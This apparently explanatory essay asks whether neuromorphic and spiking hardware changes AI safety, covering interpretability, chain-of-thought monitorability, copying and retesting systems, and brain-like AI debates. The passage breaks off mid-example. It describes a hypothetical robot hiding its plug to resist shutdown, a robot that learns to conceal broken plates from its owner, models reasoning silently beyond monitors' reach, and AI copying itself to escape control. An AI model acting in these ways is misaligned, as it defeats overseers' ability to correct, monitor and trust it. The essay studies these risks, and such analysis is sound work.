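A system can try to preserve itself even if nobody has given it a drive to survive. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which Man and Damasio cite. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Suppose the robot that learns from its owner's thanks expects five presses of the button a day for the next 100 days, then finds out that she plans to unplug it permanently tonight. If it works normally today, it will earn 5 more presses. If it spends the day hiding the plug, it will earn nothing today but can expect 495 over the other 99 days. Even if being caught would mean no more thanks at all, hiding the plug has the higher expected reward unless the robot is about 99 percent sure it will be caught.

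The robot needs a goal, a model of the future and some way to interfere, but it doesn't need a body that can die or any particular kind of chip. The same calculation would favour the same choice on a graphics processor. A chip's own lack of survival needs is therefore not a reason to feel reassured.

A built-in survival drive could still make things worse. Suppose the robot's goal is for the tables to be clear, no matter who clears them, and its owner has bought a better robot. Letting her unplug it would serve that goal. If it also had a drive to keep itself running, it would have a reason to resist, even though the new robot would do the job better. Engineers who follow Man and Damasio's proposal would be adding this reason, which the task doesn't require.

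Man and colleagues recognise the danger, asking, "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" They mention, as a solution, giving the machines more feelings so that they can understand others' interests and develop empathy. But rewarding a robot for keeping its battery charged is already easy, so engineers could build a drive for self-preservation long before they know how to build the empathy that is supposed to restrain it.

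## Whether spiking networks are easier to interpret

If a robot has learned to hide its plug from its owner, the plan is somewhere in its network. Reading its reward function won't reveal the plan, because nobody wrote it there. Interpretability researchers try to find such plans by working out what the parts of a network represent and how they combine to produce behaviour. This is still very hard, even for conventional networks. Spiking networks might seem easier to interpret, because most of their neurons are silent at any moment and the rest usually all send the same signal.

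### What a record of spikes leaves out

A complete record of a network's spikes is a table of ones and zeros, but it can leave out information that affects what happens next. With a steady input of 0.3, the leaky unit from the earlier example is silent for three steps while its level rises towards the threshold. The record shows a zero for each of these steps, even though one more input of 0.3 would make the unit fire after the third step but not after the first. To predict what the unit will do, a researcher also needs to know its level. In a digital system this is a stored number that a program can copy, but on an analogue chip someone has to measure a voltage.

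The meaning can also depend on when the spikes come. In the binary scheme described earlier, spikes in the first and third steps stand for 5, while spikes in the first and second stand for 3. A researcher who only counts spikes gets two in both cases. This is easy to correct when engineers designed the code, but when a network learned its own timing code, researchers have to work out what the timings mean.

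### Why quiet neurons can still be hard to read

The main obstacle to interpreting conventional networks is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across neurons.

Suppose the household robot has two neurons and needs to represent three features: a plate, a cable and a visitor. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

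| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | 1 | 0 |
| Cable | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Visitor | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither has a simple label. The rest of the network can still tell the features apart. To score a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activity by that neuron's number in the feature's row and adds the results. If only a cable is present, the cable scores 1 and the other two features score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores leaves only the cable.

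If a plate and a cable appear together, each scores only 0.5. If all three features appear, the activity cancels out and the network registers none of them. A network can therefore mix features more easily when few of them are active at a time.

Neurons can mix concepts without negative activity. Neurons that can only send positive spikes could fire steadily at rest and slow down to signal a negative number. They could also represent each concept with a combination of neurons. If exactly two neurons out of 100 fire at any moment, and every pair stands for a different concept, the network can represent 4,950 concepts even though 98 percent of the neurons are silent at any moment. Each neuron takes part in 99 of those concepts.

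Researchers often try to separate mixed features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that translates the original neurons' activity into a much larger set of units, most of them inactive, and then tries to reconstruct the original activity from those units. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a training objective that amounts to

reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the new units

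where λ sets how strongly training favours inactive units. In the robot's case, a successful autoencoder would turn the two neurons into three units, one each for plates, cables and visitors.

*ESSI* (2026) reports that researchers have scaled the method from a single transformer block to Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites Swann and colleagues, who found mixed features in networks that process images and control robot arms. Since mixing isn't limited to language models, we should expect it in spiking networks too unless something prevents it.

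### Limits that separate one factor from another

Some limits on activity seem to discourage mixing. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain why many neurons in the brain each respond to a single factor, such as an animal's position. It proves that this can happen when activity can't fall below zero and the network uses as little energy as possible. Energy here is each neuron's average squared activity, summed over all neurons.

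Suppose the robot tracks its battery charge and its owner's mood, which vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows only the charge needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative:

single-factor neuron = charge + 1

mixed neuron = 0.8 × charge − 0.6 × mood + 1.4

Both neurons vary by the same amount, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the mixed neuron needs a higher baseline, 1.4 instead of 1, because its lowest point comes when the charge is at −1 and the mood is at 1. Its average energy is 0.33 + 1.4², or about 2.29, compared with 0.33 + 1², or 1.33, for the single-factor neuron. If the network has to carry a fixed amount of variation, it saves energy by giving each factor its own neurons.

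The team also trained conventional networks on data that mixed six factors. Small networks separated the factors only when the training included all the limits. In deeper networks trained on more complicated data, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and were separated in the later ones.

A correction to the paper narrows the theorem to codes in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline, as in the example. When they dropped that assumption, Whittington and colleagues found a code that mixes both factors in every neuron and uses half the energy of the best code with baselines. It has two neurons for each mixture, one active when the mixture is positive and the other when it is negative, so neither needs a baseline. The code would use the same energy if each pair followed a single factor instead of a mixture, so saving energy would not favor separating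 the factors.

A spiking neuron also stays silent below a threshold, which makes it more like the neurons in the counterexample. The limits may still help in practice, since many of the team's simulated networks used units that output zero for any negative input, and these networks tended to separate factors. But the evidence for them is experimental, and none used spiking neurons.

The same paper is direct evidence against treating sparse activity as readable. When the team penalised total activity instead, the networks didn't separate the robot's two factors. Simple arithmetic suggests this is because the penalty slightly favours mixing them. If two neurons can go negative and each follows one factor, the average sizes of their activity add up to 1. If both neurons mix the factors equally, the total is about 0.94. Penalising connections to make them sparse didn't separate the factors either.

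Sparsity did help separate categories, where only one can be present at a time. It may therefore help a network separate cats from dogs but not an animal's size from its position.

The benefit in these experiments came from keeping activity nonnegative and penalizing energy use during training. Standard spiking neurons meet the first condition because they can't send fewer than zero spikes, but common units in conventional networks meet it too. The energy penalty was a term in the training objective, so programmers can use it on any chip.

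### Removing most of the connections

The best evidence that sparsity can make a language model easier to understand comes from models with sparse connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

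The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of each model (a circuit) that could still do it while they held the activity of everything else at its average. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

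The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the quotation has to close.

In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. The researchers found that it averaged a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and it did. This successful prediction is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. Very long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

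*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Some features are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions, particularly in harder tasks. It is also unclear why sparse connections helped here but not in Whittington and colleagues' simulations. The tasks may partly explain the difference, because a quotation mark is either single or double, so its type is more like a category than an independently varying factor.

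The OpenAI models didn't use spikes or neuromorphic chips. Their activity was only moderately sparse, with about a quarter of the values nonzero. SpikingBrain's activity is roughly comparable, with a spike in about 31 percent of the time slots. The models differ greatly in their connections, because SpikingBrain inherited its dense weights from a conventional model.

Hardware could plausibly still help interpretability indirectly, but only if engineers choose sparse connections. Neuromorphic chips suit the scattered connections that graphics processors handle badly, so they might run a readable sparse model more efficiently. They would help less with training. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the inefficiency of training sparse models to the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and neuromorphic chips can't yet train large language models.

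### What spiking language models add

Guoqi Li's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built both SpikingBrain and the spiking LLaMA and Qwen models described earlier. The group draws on the brain in both projects, but the contributions it lists for each are about speed, energy use and accuracy. Neither list includes a test of whether the models are easier for people to understand.

Xu and colleagues use a "semantic" principle to convert activations to spikes. A language model's normalisation layers multiply each dimension of its activity by a learned number, γ, and the team treats dimensions with a large γ as more important to meaning. Their method rounds activity in a way that protects those dimensions, which preserves accuracy. The term "semantic" is easy to misread, because the method doesn't show what any dimension means.

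The method can even make individual units less readable. To stop a few very large activations from causing rounding errors, the team applies a rotation that spreads activity over many dimensions. With two units, for example, a rotation can turn activations of 4 and 0 into 2.8 and 2.8. If the first unit had a clear meaning, both units now share it. Researchers know the rotation and can reverse it without losing information, but they have to undo the efficient encoding before they can read the model.

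Some of the group's designs also drop the nonnegativity that helped in Whittington and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues' SpikingBrain optionally allows spikes of −1 as well as 1, and Xu and colleagues use signed spikes to halve the number of time steps. So the most efficient spikes may not be the ones most likely to give each neuron a single meaning.

Existing interpretability tools should need little change for these models. Both teams first turn activations into whole-number spike counts, which an autoencoder can process like any other rounded activations. Since Xu and colleagues add spikes without training a spiking network, researchers could run the original model's autoencoder on the spiking version and check whether its features still respond to the same text. SpikingBrain would probably need a new autoencoder, because its retraining also changed the network.

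### Few people have tried the current tools

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply sparse autoencoders to a spiking network. In related work, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to a conventional, non-spiking transformer trained on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex. The transformer predicts things such as an animal's running speed and pupil position.

An older tool, Youngeun Kim and Priyadarshini Panda's Spike Activation Maps, does use spike timing. It uses the gaps between spikes to show which parts of an image influenced a spiking network. For example, a map can show that a dog's ears influenced the network, but not how the network used them.

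The most detailed recent study is *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), by Maria Papadopouli of the University of Crete and colleagues. They examined a spiking network with 11.2 million weights that sorts small images into 100 classes with about 72 percent accuracy. Its neurons rarely fire, each averaging about one spike every 14 images, even though the network receives each image four times in a row.

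For each neuron they studied, the researchers found the group of neurons in the previous layer that tended to fire at the same moments. The neuron usually stayed silent when only a few members of its group fired. Its chance of firing rose sharply once roughly 5 to 16 percent of the group fired together, which happened in only about 8 percent of cases. Its activity reliably matched the image's class only during these bursts.

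The number of group members that fired predicted the neuron's response about as well as their identities did. That makes the network simpler to describe in one way. But although firing in this network is sparse, the code is spread over many neurons, so a researcher who examines them one at a time will miss much of what the network is doing.

Papadopouli and colleagues also shuffled the network's weights within each layer. The neurons lost their characteristic responses, so those responses depend on what the network learned and not just on its layout. Random noise and deliberately misleading images also disrupted the responses, especially in the early and middle layers. These disruptions might help engineers detect tampering.

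But the groups are based on correlations. The researchers haven't yet tested whether switching off chosen groups changes the network's answers, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits, though they call this an important next step. They also didn't test whether a conventional network with the same accuracy would be harder to understand. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether spikes make interpretation easier or harder overall.

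### Reasoning that nobody writes down

People currently also learn about an AI system's plans by reading its written reasoning. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it often handles a long problem by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this gives people an unusual opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave. It also warns that reading the reasoning misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

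The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are already weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, and they gained this ability without neuromorphic hardware. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested managed problems that would take at most about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)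 finds that better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability.

A recurrent network carries its state from one moment to the next, so it can use an intermediate result later without writing it down. A system that did all its thinking in this state would leave no written reasoning to read, whether it ran on a graphics processor or a neuromorphic chip. Byrnes's brain-like AI could be such a system, since it would plan with a learned model of the world. It might be able to describe its thoughts if asked, but the description could be wrong or dishonest.

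Recurrent state can also be harder to inspect than a transformer's memory. Ordinary attention keeps a separate entry for each earlier token, so a researcher can see which ones the model used. In some of SpikingBrain's layers, each token instead adds its contribution to a running total:

new memory = old memory + contribution of the latest token

If three tokens contribute 7, 5 and 9, the total is 21, but 10, 3 and 8 give the same total, so the contributions can't be worked out from the total alone. The model's real memory is a large table of numbers rather than a single total, so researchers may be able to recover some of the contributions, but the model doesn't store them separately.

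SpikingBrain and the language model on Loihi 2 can still write text, and developers can train such models to reason in it, as Pan and colleagues did with SpikingBrain 2.0. The risk is that neuromorphic chips will give developers less reason to do this. The chips keep each unit's state beside its circuits, so recurrent reasoning takes little time and energy, while every written token takes another pass through the network. Developers who want fast, efficient robots may therefore choose designs that reason without writing text, and they could make the same choice on graphics processors.

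## Whether the system can be copied, frozen and retested

Testers can give a system many tasks and watch what it does, even when nobody can read its plans. This works well for today's models partly because a model is a file. Developers can load the same weights onto a thousand processors, so any fault they find in one copy is in every copy.

Suppose a household robot does something dangerous in one situation out of 10,000. Testers need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of 30,000 safe trials in a row is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 percent. At a minute per trial, one robot would take three weeks. A thousand simulated copies would take half an hour, and every trial could start from the same saved state, so one trial wouldn't affect the next.

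Copies also allow controlled comparisons. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by running the same network with and without particular parts. Developers can compare a model before and after retraining, restore an earlier version if the new one behaves badly, and check that the file they release is the one they tested. Rounding differences between digital chips can occasionally change a model's answer, but the weights stay the same.

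### Hinton's mortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls such a model immortal, because it can outlive any machine it runs on. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the abstract of a talk he gave for a research centre in Cambridge, explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that different machines can do exactly the same computation. A computer that learns what to do could instead use very low-power analogue circuits and exploit the quirks of its own hardware. What it learned would then work only on that hardware and be lost when the hardware failed. This is the mortal computation that Ororbia and Friston build on, though Hinton's version doesn't require a machine to maintain itself.

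Backpropagation suits such a machine badly because, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, it needs perfect knowledge of the network's forward computation. Nobody has that for a circuit full of quirks. In November 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm as an alternative, partly with low-power analogue hardware in mind. It runs the network forwards on both real and made-up data, and each layer adjusts itself to respond more strongly to the real data.

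*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each connection then changes according to the difference in its voltage between the two runs, so the measurements already include the effects of the circuit's irregularities.

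A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge by training a younger machine to mimic its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital copies can share what they learn much faster. If one copy's training raises a weight by 0.06 and another's raises it by 0.02, both can raise it by the average, 0.04, and benefit from each other's data. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, imagines thousands of identical agents doing this with thousands of datasets.

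Hinton thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, partly because backpropagation scales better than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware. He therefore isn't predicting that mortal computers will outperform digital ones.

### Why one chip's weights don't suit another

Suppose that manufacturing differences make one analogue chip multiply stored weights by 1.2 and another by 0.8. A connection on the first chip learns a weight of 0.5, so it delivers 0.6 at each step, and the leaky unit from the earlier example fires on every second step. If an engineer copies the weight to the second chip, the connection there delivers 0.4, and the unit fires on every third step.

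The second chip would need a weight of 0.75 to behave as the first does with a weight of 0.5. Digital copies can average their weights, but averaging these two gives 0.625, which is too strong for the first chip and too weak for the second.

Real chips have many such differences. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) explains that mismatched transistors make each neuron and synapse on BrainScaleS-2 respond differently to similar input. Engineers therefore calibrate the chip by adjusting individual circuits until they behave more alike. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes calibrating each chip separately and storing the results. On the prototype that learned to play Pong, calibration brought the neurons' time constants to within 5 percent of their targets.

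*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* also tested how closely learned weights are fitted to the circuits they were learned on. With learning switched off, a trained network on an uncalibrated chip aimed the paddle well enough to catch the ball from 85 percent of positions. The researchers then randomly reassigned its output units to different physical neurons on the same chip, a reasonable stand-in for moving the network to another chip. Its score fell to 47 percent. After 50,000 more rounds of learning, it recovered to 81 percent. But networks that learned from scratch on the uncalibrated chip reached 80 percent in the same number of rounds, so the old weights gave no apparent lasting advantage.

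The same chip may not behave identically on every run either, because of the electrical noise that made the Pong network vary its moves. Many digital models also make random choices, but a tester can replay them by reusing the random seed.

Training can correct for a chip's quirks if the network runs on the chip during training. Cramer and colleagues ran their network on BrainScaleS-2, recorded its spikes and voltages, calculated the weight changes on an ordinary computer and loaded the new weights onto the chip. The chip recognised 97.6 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 98.0 percent for the same network in software. When the researchers deliberately detuned the circuits, training hardly suffered until the mismatch exceeded 30 percent. This is good evidence that analogue chips can learn well, but the weights may work so well partly because they fit that one chip.

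How closely a trained network is tied to its chip varies with the circuit, and is partly a design choice. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026), weights copied from software kept 93.3 percent accuracy when the transistors were closely matched. With a larger mismatch, such as smaller transistors might have, the median fell to 76.7 percent and the worst case to 53 percent. Retraining the four worst cases on their own circuits raised their accuracy from 53–63 percent to 88–96 percent. By contrast, *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports only slight variation when researchers ran the same classification task repeatedly on each of five analogue chips.

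All these experiments measured how well small networks did a simple task. None tested whether something like a habit of honesty would survive the move to another chip.

### Making one model fit many chips

A company that wants to sell a language model on thousands of analogue chips needs weights that work on all of them. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated running the language model Phi-4 on arrays of analogue memory one day after programming the weights. Without special preparation, the model's average score fell from 74.4 to 27.0 percent.

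Karfakis and Gupta then recovered most of the loss, reaching 72.2 percent without retraining the model. In their design, the largest weight in each array sets the scale for the whole array, so a few large weights squeeze the others into a small part of the range, where the hardware's errors can swamp them. They spread out the large weights with a rotation like the one Xu and colleagues apply to activations. When the largest value falls from 4 to 2.8, as in the earlier example, the scale shrinks by 30 percent, and so does the effect of a given error in the memory. Digital circuits undo the rotation afterwards.

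In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a model's weights during training so that it learns to tolerate chips whose exact errors nobody can predict. The adapted model learns to imitate the original from text the original generates, which takes less than 1 percent as much text as the original training did. With simulated hardware noise, the adapted models did about as well as models whose weights had been rounded to four bits for digital chips.

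This resembles the teaching Hinton describes, and it doesn't look especially slow or painful. But the student starts with the teacher's weights, so the result doesn't show how quickly one analogue machine could teach an unrelated one.

With either method, the developer keeps a digital master file that testers can copy, examine and restore. Each chip then runs an imperfect copy. If one chip in 100 had a dangerous fault, testers would need to try about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty one. Manufacturers of other products test samples this way, so it is feasible but costs more than testing a single file.

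Ulmann and colleagues warn that weights in analogue memory can drift during operation, so even a frozen model may change, and the system may need periodic recalibration or retraining. A safety test could therefore go out of date even if the model never learned anything new. BrainScaleS-2 avoids this problem because it stores each weight as a six-bit digital number, as *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) explains. Engineers can save and copy those numbers exactly, even though the circuits that use them differ.

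### Nanowire networks

*Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) discusses devices that would be much harder to copy. To make a nanowire network, researchers put a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random and cross one another, so every network is different. Electrical signals passing through the junctions between wires can change how well those junctions conduct. Individual wires can also break and reconnect, which changes the wiring.

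Rager and Webster knew of no way to train a network by controlling these changes alone. Researchers often use the network as a "reservoir" instead. The reservoir turns an input into a complicated pattern of signals, and researchers train a simpler system to interpret the pattern. The reservoir itself remains a black box, which Rager and Webster consider a major challenge for interpretability.

Milano, Cultrera and colleagues (2023), in *Tomography of memory engrams in self-organizing nanowire connectomes*, show how little of a network's state can be read from outside. Their silver nanowire networks were one centimetre on each side and had about 100 million junctions. The team attached 16 contacts and used 208 electrical measurements to map how well each region conducted. The map could show details about 2 millimetres across, but a square of that size contains about 4 million junctions.

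According to *Emergence of winner-takes-all connectivity paths in random nanowire networks*, a network's memory is distributed across it but encoded in specific conducting paths, which a coarse map could easily miss. Some of the state also fades after a signal ends, so a tester can't simply pause the network and examine it later. Even with a perfect map, nobody knows how to build a second network with the same 100 million junctions.

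Rager and Webster thought that the networks' mostly short-term memory made them less likely to keep improving themselves, and that longer-lasting memory would increase the risk. Milano and colleagues found that short-term changes could turn into long-lasting conducting patterns. This is a step toward the kind of memory that worried Rager and Webster, but forming lasting patterns is still very far from being able to plan.

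They also worried that cheap production could eventually let hobbyists experiment with the devices, which would make AI development harder to monitor. But in a summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowires than from conventional hardware, because conventional designs attract far more investment and nanowire devices still have manufacturing problems. The later nanowire research described here gives no strong reason to reverse that judgement.

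### Systems that keep learning

A perfect copy of the tested system is less useful if the system changes after the test. Suppose the household robot can admit to breaking a plate or hide the pieces. When it leaves the laboratory, its value for admitting the breakage is 0.8 and its value for hiding it is 0, so it passes an honesty test. It keeps learning at home, still moving each value halfway towards the latest reward.

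The robot breaks two plates and admits it both times, but its annoyed owner doesn't press the "thank you" button. The value of admitting falls to 0.4 and then 0.2. After breaking a third plate, the robot tries hiding the pieces. Its owner sees a clean floor and presses the button, so the value of hiding rises to 0.5. The testers' result was correct when they tested the robot, but the robot now prefers to hide what it has broken.

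The robot could learn this on a graphics processor too. Neuromorphic chips with on-chip learning, such as those that use three-factor rules, may simply do it with less energy. They can also do it very fast. After its neurons were shuffled, the Pong network recovered in 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds. But that chip also simulated the game. A household robot has to wait for its owner to react, so its rewards would usually arrive much more slowly.

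On digital hardware, developers can switch off learning after the test or restrict which connections can change. They can also save the weights every night, run the safety tests on a copy and restore the previous version if the new one fails. If 100,000 robots each learned separately, giving every robot the full 30,000 one-minute trials would take 50 million hours of computing, so developers would have to test a sample of the robots or run far fewer trials.

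Developers can also test the learning process before they release the robot. They could put a thousand identical copies in different simulated homes and find out which experiences make them dishonest. If the robots started out with different analogue circuits, a tester couldn't easily tell whether a robot's home or its chip had made it dishonest.

### Harder to audit, harder to steal

In WIRED's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Has a Hopeful Plan for Keeping Future AI Friendly*, Hinton reasons that analogue systems that can't be copied would be less dangerous because they couldn't transfer weights to one another. They would have no efficient way to pool what they had learned, so each one, like a person, would absorb less information.

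Such a system would also be harder to steal. A thief who gets a digital model's weights can run as many copies as they can afford, and an AI trying to escape its developers' control might copy itself to another computer. If everything a system had learned were stored in one analogue device, a thief would have to take the device, and its owners could shut the system down permanently by destroying that device.

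But a thief might still send the device many queries and train a digital model to imitate its answers. On a chip like BrainScaleS-2, a thief could copy the digital weights and retrain them on another chip. Companies also have a commercial reason to give up this protection. They may want to run one model on thousands of analogue chips, and such a model has a master file that someone can steal.

If a neuromorphic system's learned state couldn't be copied, outside testers would need access to the original device and couldn't repeat a surprising result on an identical one. If the system learned something harmful, its developers would have no earlier version to restore. They might also hesitate to destroy a dangerous device that held years of useful knowledge. A system that planned ahead might have more reason to resist being switched off if no backup could pursue its goals.

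But Hinton also argues that machines that can't share their weights learn less than machines that can. The most capable AI is therefore likely to be digital. If so, developers will still be able to copy it for testing, but they will also have to deal with the risk of theft.

### Separating spikes, analogue physics and learning

Using spikes makes little difference to whether a system can be copied, frozen and retested, since most neuromorphic systems are fully digital, as Cramer and colleagues note. Engineers can save and copy a spiking network on a digital chip, but they may need to save more than its weights. A complete snapshot also includes each unit's level, any changing thresholds or eligibility traces, and the spikes still travelling between cores.

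If engineers left out the levels, a unit that was about to fire would have to start building up its input again. A recurrent network on a graphics processor also has a running state to save, so saving that state is a manageable engineering problem on either kind of chip.

The table compares the main cases:

| System | Can developers copy it exactly? | Does it stay as tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model on a graphics processor or digital neuromorphic chip | Yes | Yes |
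| Continually learning model on either kind of chip | Yes, at any chosen moment | No |
| Frozen model on an analogue chip with digital weights | Only the weights | Mostly, apart from noise and changes in the circuits |
| Frozen model in analogue memory | Only approximately | Not indefinitely, because weights can drift |
| Nanowire network | No | No, because signals change it and some changes fade |

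A system on analogue hardware is difficult to copy exactly, and its behaviour can drift even when it is frozen. If a system keeps learning while in use, its test results go out of date on any hardware, including the graphics processors that run most AI today.

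## What progress in neuromorphic hardware should change in our expectations

The warning that "neuromorphic AI" is an especially dangerous kind of AI comes from an older debate about AI modelled on the brain. Someone reading about a new neuromorphic chip may have heard this warning, but the people in that debate hardly discussed chips.

### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's curve

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "neuromorphic AI" to mean a system whose programmers borrow elements from biology without reproducing it faithfully. We already know some of the brain's principles, such as learning from reward. He thought a few more might be enough to cobble together a general intelligence.

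Bostrom preferred that people work out intelligence mathematically, from first principles, rather than copy the brain. He compared copying the brain to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers, which doesn't require understanding the subject. A team that copied the brain might likewise succeed without knowing how its system would behave as it grew more intelligent. He objected to brute-force methods, such as running simulated evolution on enormous computers, for the same reason.

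His book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, also considers whole brain emulation, which means making a digital copy of a particular person's brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises the argument that brain-like AI is more dangerous than either emulation or AI that programmers design from the ground up. On this argument, brain-like AI would be messier than a designed system, so it would be harder to align with whatever values its makers chose. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that a faithful copy of a decent person would have.

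Bostrom didn't conclude that everyone should work on emulation, because he expected the research to lead to brain-like AI before it produced a digital person. Even a successful emulation might only postpone the problem, because somebody would probably still build a more powerful designed AI later, and humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth still thinks emulation is worth having first, because copies of capable, ethical people who could think much faster than we do would handle the later transition better.

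Eth also drew the ranking as a curve, with similarity to the human brain along the bottom and expected safety up the side. As similarity increases, a system gets messier and safety falls slowly. Close to a complete copy, human values come with the design and safety rises steeply, so the curve looks like a J. An invented formula gives roughly this shape:

safety = 0.6 × (1 − s) + s⁸

Here s runs from 0, for a system quite unlike a brain, to 1, for a perfect copy. The formula gives 0.6 when s is 0, about 0.24 when s is 0.7, and 1 when s is 1. By this formula, a system 70 percent of the way to a brain would be less safe than one quite unlike a brain.

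The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data, and its left end looks too high today. Bostrom hoped for designed systems that people could prove theorems about. Today's language models count as designed AI by Eth's definition, but nobody can prove much about what they will do. If such provable systems aren't available, brain-like AI loses part of its disadvantage. The right end may be too high as well. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an emulated person would have new abilities and live in very different surroundings, and might not stay as moral as the original.

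A more serious problem is that the curve has only one axis for similarity. An AI with an excellent copy of the cortex and no social drives could be at the same point as one with a crude cortex and a good copy of those drives. Byrnes would be far more worried about the first, because it would be intelligent without caring about anyone.

### A more hopeful argument, and a co-author's second thoughts

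David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly took a more optimistic view in a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They argued that people should think of an AI as human if it copied the essential computations of human thought, though safety researchers usually warn against thinking of AI that way. People know a great deal about human drives, so developers could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

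Jilk and colleagues also suggested that drives to interact with others may be essential for developing intelligence, and that developers could build on those drives to make AI friendly. Byrnes thinks most social drives are optional. If Jilk and colleagues are right, developers would have to include some social drives to get a capable system, and the system that Byrnes fears would be harder to build than he expects. But a system could want company without wanting to be kind, just as a confidence trickster may enjoy other people's company and learn a lot from them before robbing them.

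Herd returned to the paper in 2025, in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*. He still endorses much of its logic, but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he says he only half endorsed at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. In the comments he gives two reasons he thinks the approach isn't enough. An AI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, people are not reliably good without a society to keep them in check, and an AI wouldn't live under the same constraints.

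The second reason is stronger, because better neuroscience wouldn't remove it. Herd observes that ordinary people with normal instincts have gone along with atrocities, out of self-interest, fear for their families or beliefs that suited them. A perfect copy of human drives would include that tendency.

Minai, who is among those still hopeful, argues that we should base our expectations of AI's safety much more on animals, and especially humans, because theirs is the only general intelligence we know.

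These writers disagree about a design, and all their arguments would apply equally to a brain-like program running on graphics processors. Eth lists computing hardware as the only major technology that all three routes need directly. Bostrom's book treats hardware separately, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He worried that more computing power of any kind would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding.

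### What we learn from knowing the chip

Knowing what chip a system uses can still reasonably change our estimate of its goals if the chip is a clue to the system's design. In probability theory, the design "screens off" the chip if, once we know the design, learning what the chip is doesn't change our estimate.

Suppose that developers build 1,000 brain-like systems, 800 of them on graphics processors and 200 on neuromorphic chips, and give human-like social drives to 20 percent whichever chip they use. You hear that a new system is brain-like, so you put the chance that it has such drives at 20 percent. Then you learn that it runs on a neuromorphic chip. Of the 200 systems on those chips, 40 have social drives, which is still 20 percent:

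P(social drives | brain-like, neuromorphic chip) = P(social drives | brain-like) = 0.2

Now suppose that laboratories with neuromorphic chips are keener on neuroscience and copy the drives more often. The total can stay at 200 while the split changes:

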